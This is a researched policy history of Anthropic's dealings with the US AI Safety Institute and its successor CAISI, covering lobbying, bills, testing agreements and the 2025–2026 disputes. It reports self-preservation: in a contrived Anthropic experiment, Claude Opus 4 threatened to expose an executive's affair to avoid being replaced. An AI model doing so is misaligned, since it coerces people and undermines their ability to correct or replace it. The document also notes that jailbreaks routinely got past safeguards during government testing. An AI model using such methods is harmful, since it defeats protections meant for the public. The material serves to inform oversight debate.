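# Anthropic and the US AI Safety Institute, before and after it became CAISI

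## What Anthropic asked of Congress, 2023–2024

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, was one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement with the institute. Anthropic began asking Congress to spend more on NIST's AI work before the institute existed, and in 2024 it also asked Congress to establish the institute in law.

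### An office without a statute

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists set national standards for weights and measures, and later worked on DNA profiling, speech recognition and bias in facial recognition. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) explains that NIST is a non-regulatory agency and that companies work with it because they find its standards and tests useful.

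The institute followed from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it days later at the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Rob Reich, who worked at the institute, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that its main purpose was to design and run the tests in voluntary commitments. The White House had already negotiated these with the AI companies, so the institute depended on the companies' consent from the start.

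Congress had passed no law creating the institute. An administration can close, shrink or redirect an office that its predecessor set up on its own authority, but a president needs Congress to change the law before abolishing an office that a statute requires. Trump revoked Biden's order soon after he returned to the White House in January 2025. The revocation did not itself undo the institute, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, but no law required the new administration to keep it. Codifying the institute would have put that requirement into law.

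A statute would still not have guaranteed the institute any money. Congress authorizes a program in one law, which says what the program may do and often caps its spending, and appropriates the money in another, usually year by year. Either can happen without the other. David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* that NIST got $10 million to establish the institute in fiscal 2024 without an authorizing statute, while Congress cut the agency's overall budget by more than 10 percent.

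### The 2023 case for NIST

In April 2023, seven months before the institute existed, Anthropic published *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, which proposed that Congress raise funding for NIST's AI programs by $15 million over the fiscal 2023 level. That sum included the $5 million increase NIST had requested and another $10 million. Anthropic had already called for a better-resourced NIST in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee and in formal comments to the government. The paper argued that measurement has to come before effective regulation, because a regulator cannot hold an AI system to a safety threshold without a way to tell whether the system meets it. Other people were then calling for a new federal agency, mandatory compliance rules or a pause in AI development. Anthropic saw merit in these ideas but proposed the funding increase as something Congress could do at once.

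The accompanying memo, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), compares NIST's budget requests with what Congress granted. The fiscal 2020 request was the last that Congress met in full, and it led to 12 new AI positions at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off from the start of 2022, and funding stagnated between fiscal 2022 and 2023. NIST had also reduced the increases it requested, from $25 million for fiscal 2021 to $5 million for fiscal 2024. All these figures are approximate because NIST's budget documents combine AI with other programs in some years. Anthropic recommended 22 new positions, which would have doubled the AI staff. NIST had already requested about 11 of them.

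Anthropic wanted NIST to catalogue the tests that companies and academics already used, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design new ones where they fell short. NIST would also write standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosing information about complex systems. The most ambitious proposal was a central testbed for large language models, modelled on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. Participation would be voluntary, and developers could use the testbed to catch risks before release and to compare their models with the state of the art.

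Two months later, in a comment of 6 June 2023 on AI accountability, Anthropic (2023) recommended that the government mandate external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to expose its flaws, before developers release advanced models. It named NIST as one body that could run such tests centrally. It also wanted good testing options to exist before the requirement took effect, so measurement would still come before obligation, as it had in April.

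### The testing agreement and the first joint test

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", as quoted by Waters in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*.

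What the company gives the testers limits how rigorous such a test can be. UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute. In the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one commentator inferred that the British testers had only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Evaluators with shallow access can miss dangerous abilities that users, who have far more time, later find.

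The two institutes ran their first joint test that autumn, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. It covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a development set of tasks, looked for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. It proposed a command, and the testers' software executed it in a sealed virtual computer and returned the output to the model for the next step.

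NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results for cyberattacks and for software and AI development:

| Task | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges, share solved | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (0% = no improvement, 100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
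| Software engineering, success rate | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning, success rate | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean little. On the American cybersecurity set, the scores of 32.5 and 35 percent represent 13 and 14 challenges out of 40. With so few tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, the unaided model scored well below human experts in every category the Americans tested except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model answer requests it should refuse, against the model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The British testers, who also had private jailbreaks, routinely got past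 the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems.

Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model, and the public received them four weeks after the release, on 19 November. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as evidence that the model was or was not safe to release. They had limited access time, tested a narrow set of domains, and used methods that were still changing. This was roughly the voluntary testing that Anthropic had proposed in 2023, and the company still decided whether to release the model.

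### Letters, lobbying and two bills

The next president could close the institute, which limited the value of an agreement with it. During 2024 a broad coalition formed to seek funding for the institute and a law authorizing it. Anthropic was slow to sign the coalition's letters. In April more than 80 organizations asked congressional appropriators to grant NIST's $48 million request for AI work in fiscal 2025. The list that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also signed a 29 July letter urging the responsible Senate and House committees to authorize the institute, but Anthropic did not.

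Those absences are weak evidence of opposition. A month before the April letter, Anthropic had promised in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) to press for more funding for both NIST and the institute. In September, the company endorsed a House bill in its own name. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic among eleven endorsers, along with OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Scale AI.

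Anthropic signed a letter dated 21 October 2024 that asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers to authorize the institute before the session ended. More than 60 organizations signed it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM, Lockheed Martin, Palantir, several universities, and non-profits such as Public Knowledge and Encode Justice. The signatories argued that other countries were founding their own safety institutes, and that the United States would let those countries write the rules if Congress did not act. They wanted the House and Senate to merge two bills that had already passed in committee, and to give the institute resources as well as authority.

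It is difficult to establish how hard Anthropic lobbied for this in private. Its federal lobbying spending rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). *AI Lobby Expands* reports that Anthropic went from three outside lobbyists to five over the same period and hired an in-house lobbyist. But Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024), filed that March, lists only "Artificial intelligence policy" under specific issues. It names no bill or agency, so it doesn't show how much of the money was spent on lobbying about the institute.

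The two bills differed more than the joint letter suggested. The Senate's S. 4178, from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, would have kept the institute's name and given it its own section in NIST's founding statute. As reported by the committee, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have required NIST to establish the institute within 90 days. The institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. A separate voluntary program, run with the Energy Department, would have tested developers' models for cyberattack abilities and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Material that a company marked confidential would have been shared only between that company and the government's testers.

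Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House bill, H.R. 9497, which called the office the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025 and expired after six years. The center could run evaluations but could not require any company to share data. Neither bill gave NIST new enforcement powers, and the House bill also barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company gave NIST for this work to regulate that company.

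Neither bill became law. H.R. 9497 passed the Science Committee on 11 September 2024, and the American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), lists no later action. S. 4178 reached the Senate calendar only on 18 December, about two weeks before the session ended, and both bills lapsed with that Congress. AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI legislation, marks the Senate bill as defunct. By then Ted Cruz, a vocal critic of Biden's AI order, was about to take over the Senate Commerce Committee, although Bloomberg Government also found Republican senators who wanted NIST's AI work to continue. NIST's funding for fiscal 2025 was also unsettled. Senate appropriators had backed its full request, but the House version, by Robusto's account, fell $83.5 million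 short. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee took up codification again in June 2026.

### Tester or regulator

The public-interest case for codifying the institute did not depend on trusting the companies. Robusto argued that someone has to build shared tests and standards, and that no single firm has the incentive or the position to do it. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* cited how much the office had done in about a year, including the testing agreements and its part in forming an international network of similar institutes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted the office to run its own tests because company staff have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. It also thought both bills were too small for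 the job.

Yet there is reason to be suspicious, because a government body that can test models only with the company's permission and cannot block a release is about the most comfortable form of oversight an AI developer could hope for. Most of the large American developers supported it. In the bill Anthropic had endorsed, the clause that barred regulators from using shared information drew the sharpest criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) called it "highly risky" because officials might learn of an urgent danger through testing and be unable to act on it.

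In 2024 Anthropic wanted the law to require some testing of AI models, which does not fit a simple preference for being left alone. In its March post the company said that testing under its own safety policy was "insufficient" because a single private company was making the decisions. It expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement for the wide release of AI models. It wanted a small set of legally mandated tests where companies had poor incentives to police themselves, and said governments might carry out some of these, particularly on national security.

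The same post also gives reasons to go slowly. Anthropic wrote that regulations are hard to remove once passed and that nobody yet knew which standards to test against, so it would argue for the "minimal viable policy". In June 2023 it had urged the government to mandate external testing before release. By March 2024 it expected a mandate "ultimately", after a period of practice runs, and neither of the bills in the October letter contained such a mandate.

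Anthropic's support for these bills is about equally consistent with a sincere belief that measurement had to come first and with a hope that regulation would go no further than measurement. The information clause is the best evidence for telling the two apart, but it is mixed. Measurement does not require a promise that regulators will never use the results, and a company that expected mandatory testing had some reason to object to one. But a voluntary tester gets only what companies choose to share, and some might have shared very little without that protection. Endorsing a bill also does not mean endorsing every clause in it. Still, of everything Anthropic backed in these two years, this clause is the hardest to reconcile with its argument that measurement was a step towards regulation.

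## The change of administration and the renaming, 2025

### The institute in early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Three days later he issued a new order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that month, in which he directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. It required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions that conflicted with American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed, and gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The order did not mention the institute, leaving its future open.

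Elizabeth Kelly, the director who had overseen the institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, left in early February, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. NIST's director had left at the start of the year. The institute took no part in the February AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI.

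On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, which would leave the institute "gutted". Federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, and most of the institute's staff were new. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that NIST could lose up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff.

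The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked in the offices that run the semiconductor subsidy program. Axios (2025) found no technical staff among the 73. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted to build on its voluntary standards. In early March, though, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that, according to Biometric Update, included instructions to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

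### The March submission and the May letter

On 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for the Action Plan. One was to "Preserve the AI Safety Institute" in the Commerce Department and build on its testing agreements. Anthropic listed this under national security, alongside export controls on chips and better security at AI companies. It wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Homeland Security departments. The testing would require classified computing facilities and staff who understood both AI and national security.

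This framing suited the new administration. Trump's January order had named economic competitiveness and national security among the aims of AI policy. Anthropic divided its submission between security and prosperity, and adopted the order's word "dominance". It had made the security argument before Trump returned to office, suggesting in March 2024 that governments might run mandatory tests, particularly on national security. But nearly everything it now wanted from government testers concerned security, whereas in 2023 it had asked NIST for a general testbed for language models.

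Anthropic also wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. The government first needed the means to gather and weigh that evidence. As in 2023, measurement was to come before obligation, but the proposal was weaker than Anthropic's June 2023 call for mandatory external testing before release. It did not specify an outside tester, and the requirement depended on evidence that did not yet exist or that nobody had yet judged sufficient.

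The submission offered some evidence of this kind. Anthropic's own tests had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, to help with aspects of biological weapons development. Voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed the finding. Anthropic did not say whether this was enough to justify a requirement, what would be enough, or who should decide, so an official could agree with the principle without acting on it.

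Anthropic's other example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. Anthropic did not think R1 had dangerous capabilities, but the model had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to quickly test any powerful model, foreign or domestic.

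In May Anthropic again appealed to Congress on the institute's behalf. With 23 other organizations, it asked appropriators for an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, in a letter that Public Knowledge (2025) published on the 15th. The signatories called the money critical to NIST's running of the AI Safety Institute. Trump's budget outline, released two weeks earlier, had given NIST a single line and did not mention its AI work.

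This reversed the pattern of the similar letter of April 2024. This time Anthropic signed and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not. Google and Meta did not sign either. Signing a letter is a small step, but Anthropic did it when the institute had few supporters in the administration, and the letter used the name that Lutnick would abolish 19 days later.

### What Lutnick kept, added and dropped

The administration seems to have settled on the new name late. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept "safety" in the name and gave the office largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that "these standards" would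 no longer limit innovators. This description was odd because the office's testing was voluntary and it had no power to limit anyone.

CAISI kept much of the institute's practical work. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards.

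Lutnick added several tasks that concerned other countries. CAISI would assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in them, and track the adoption of foreign AI. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement. At home, CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in the government. OpenAI had asked for something similar in March, when it proposed turning the institute into a single "front door" for companies.

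Lutnick never listed what the office would stop doing, so it is harder to establish what he dropped. His statement uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The institute had worked with foreign partners on reducing risks and, in its 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had measured the model's skill at AI development. Lutnick's list mentions neither, though his phrase "such as" left room for other subjects. But a focus on demonstrable risks discourages research on whether a model might act against its developers' wishes, because in 2025 the main evidence for that came from contrived experiments.

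In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed. They accepted that security work is easier to define and measure, but thought it might be too narrow to deal with catastrophic threats. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie took the opposite view, that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. MacKenzie's reading has held up better for the testing that Anthropic took part in, but the critics had a point about the office's stated purpose, since Lutnick had removed the general goal of reducing AI risks.

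### Anthropic's wording from June to September

Anthropic commented on the change within the month, when Jack Clark testified on 25 June before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic was "heartened" that CAISI would continue voluntary agreements and lead security evaluations, including of Chinese models. He did not object to the new name or to Lutnick's explanation of it.

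But Clark also wanted federal testers to examine "further afield risks" that were missing from Lutnick's list, as well as national security risks. His example came from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers made Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had made the situation extreme on purpose and had not seen such behavior in real use. Still, the danger came from the model's own conduct, while Lutnick's examples all concerned people misusing a model. Clark repeated the request aloud at the hearing, according to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

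The White House's Action Plan, published on 23 July, gave CAISI more to do than Lutnick had (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, help write guidance for federal agencies that test AI, and bring evaluators together at least twice a year. It would also work with the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and on methods for controlling AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the plan also called on CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models' national security risks. The plan therefore brought back some research on the behavior of the models themselves, but justified it on defense and national security grounds.

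Anthropic welcomed the plan the same day. It was glad that the administration had affirmed CAISI's work. It encouraged continued investment in the center, commended the research on interpretability and control, and urged CAISI to focus on the most "acute national security risks". A month earlier, Clark had asked for testing beyond national security. The two requests are compatible if Anthropic thought a small office should deal with the worst dangers first. But Anthropic no longer asked CAISI to test for behavior like the blackmail, and it did not explain why.

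Anthropic still wanted legal duties for developers. In the same July statement, it called for national rules requiring the leading companies to assess catastrophic risks and report publicly on their safety testing, and it said the plan should have done more on this. It did not ask for CAISI to have the power to compel tests.

In September, Clark again raised the office's lack of a statute when he answered written questions from committee members. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) asked Congress to "permanently authorize" CAISI, which was in substance what Anthropic had wanted for the institute in 2024. He was "very supportive" of CAISI's mandate to test foreign systems. He also wanted Congress to strengthen the center's ability to evaluate all frontier models confidentially before their wide release, particularly those from authoritarian countries.

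Clark also applied the new name retroactively, writing that Anthropic had signed its August 2024 agreement with "the U.S. CAISI". Lutnick introduced that name nine months after the signing. In 2024 NIST had said the agreements were for research on how to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks". Clark used almost the same sentence but added "national security relevant" before "capabilities".

Two days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described a year of joint work without mentioning the American office's old name, although the office had been called CAISI for only about three months of that year. Using an organization's current name is ordinary courtesy, and Anthropic did the same for UK AISI. But a reader new to the subject would not have learned from the paper that the work began under Biden.

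The post describes much deeper access than outsiders had inferred from the 2024 tests. The two governments' testers examined several versions of Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, before and after release. They received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about the safeguards and their known weaknesses. They were in daily contact with Anthropic during critical periods. The testers found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. In one case it redesigned the underlying structure instead of fixing a single fault.

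Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, whereas the two institutes had published the results of the 2024 test themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) confirmed that the work had led to concrete improvements, but gave no results and referred readers to the companies' posts. The testers had gained access, but the public learned less from them directly this time. NIST also presented the work as an assignment from Trump to CAISI through the Action Plan, although by its own account the help to developers had gone on for a year and the plan was two months old.

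### Chips, state laws and David Sacks

Anthropic was much less accommodating on two other subjects. One was the export of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. In March, Anthropic had asked the administration to restrict these exports. When the administration decided in the summer to allow them, Anthropic objected in its response to the Action Plan, and Clark objected again in his September answers. On 2 December Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who had joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in China's ability to catch up. He also criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

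Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed because it offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Anthropic said it preferred one national standard, but also supported SB 53, a California bill that required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

These positions brought Anthropic into open conflict with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Clark had described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature". On 14 October Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains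 control of its regulator, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that its smaller competitors would struggle with.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within days, Sacks wrote that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). 404 Media also quotes the charge that Anthropic wanted to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states.

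Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed what the company had done with the administration, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and recalled that it had praised the Action Plan. He did not withdraw Anthropic's positions on chips or state laws. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that many startups were Anthropic's customers. The exemption is a good answer for SB 53, but Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, and one carefully drafted bill does not settle that complaint.

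Amodei also defended Anthropic's hiring, saying that it had recruited from both parties and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. According to The Daily Beast, the Biden officials Anthropic had hired included Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, who joined in March. She had left the government only weeks before. There is no sign that her move affected the testing, but it was awkward for an office whose usefulness depends on being independent of the companies it tests.

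Amodei did not mention CAISI, although the testing partnership would have been an obvious item for his list. It had continued under both presidents, and NIST had praised it less than four weeks earlier. He gave no reason for leaving it out. He may have done so because Sacks was attacking Anthropic over regulation, or because he didn't want to draw CAISI into the quarrel.

### Adaptation or acceptance

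Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 may have helped preserve government testing, but nobody can show that it did. The institute had no basis in statute, and for several weeks early that year it looked likely to lose most of its staff. An argument about AI safety in general would have had little chance with this administration, so Anthropic argued from national security, three months before Lutnick adopted the same terms. The testing continued and became more thorough. But Lutnick had spoken well of NIST before Anthropic wrote to the White House, and OpenAI had also proposed keeping the office in some form.

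The less flattering reading is that Anthropic accepted a narrower office because it was good enough for the company. In support of this reading, Anthropic repeatedly contradicted the administration in public on chips and state laws, which hurt it somewhat politically, but it never objected to the narrowing of CAISI's mission. Clark's request in June came closest to an objection, and neither Anthropic's July statement nor his September answers repeated it. Anthropic probably wasn't trying to avoid embarrassing tests, because it had published the blackmail experiment itself.

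On the scope of the testing, the second reading fits the evidence better, but Anthropic had mostly narrowed its request before Lutnick narrowed the office. In March it asked the White House to preserve an institute that tested for national security risks, and it got one in June. Anthropic did not give way on the office's survival. In May it asked for funding in a request that the other large developers did not sign, and in September it again asked Congress for a law.

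## Testing and conflict with the White House, 2026

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, kept its testing agreement with Anthropic. For most of the year, the company cooperated with CAISI while suing the Pentagon.

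Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude under their 2025 agreement. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that after the talks failed, the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

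In August a federal judge in California found one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

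The ban had exceptions even inside the Pentagon. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, reportedly kept its access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, under an existing waiver. Officials evidently found Anthropic's technology too useful to give up, even though they considered the company a supply chain risk.

### Three heads of CAISI in four months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Other outlets reported that he held the job for four days.

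Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. She wrote that Commerce chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal corrected its story, which had originally said that Burns would leave CAISI.

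The two accounts disagree mainly about whether Burns had started the job, and Mitchell's does not contradict the Post's on the motive. The timing, two months into the Pentagon dispute, makes the Post's explanation more likely, and the Commerce official did not cite a conflict of interest. That would have been a reasonable objection to appointing Burns, since he would have been testing the models of a company he had just left. Elizabeth Kelly's move from the institute to Anthropic in 2025 had raised the same problem in reverse.

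Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department had announced him in April as the next director without saying so.

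Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November the center still had none, and Raman was doing both jobs, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

By then the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the one Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

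### New agreements and the June order

Testing continued despite the leadership turnover. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which let testers measure what a model could do if someone got past its protections. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

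CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not say how the terms had changed or when Anthropic had accepted them. Anthropic had at least not made its cooperation with CAISI conditional on a settlement with the Pentagon.

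On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second testing system. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking ..." for the cyber abilities of advanced models. NIST was one of several bodies they had to consult. The NSA's director then decides which models cross a classified threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

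The government asks participating developers to hand over a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and need to find weaknesses in their own systems. Participation is voluntary. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objected that the NSA would both help set the standard and decide who met it, with no outside check. It also warned that developers might not take part because they could not see what the government was testing or whether it treated companies equally.

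Anthropic had asked for part of this in March 2025, but it had wanted NIST to develop the tests. Under the order, the NSA and two departments led the work and NIST only advised. Arguing for government testing almost entirely on national security grounds had always carried the risk that national security agencies would take over the testing.

### The halt in publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI and told it to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote about this on 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He wanted CAISI to continue its work and publish as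 much of it as possible.

Budd praised the NSA's expertise, wanted it to work with CAISI, and did not criticize the administration's security aims. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and AI companies, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese products by publishing its tests of DeepSeek's models. A complete halt would have ended work that Lutnick himself had assigned to CAISI.

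The halt was not complete, at least at first. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The public therefore learned something about CAISI's measurements of Claude, but only because the testers needed an American model for comparison.

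In late November this was still the news item on the center's page. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and by November the Associated Press described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The biggest clash over Anthropic's models came in June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were two configurations of the same model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defended critical software, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

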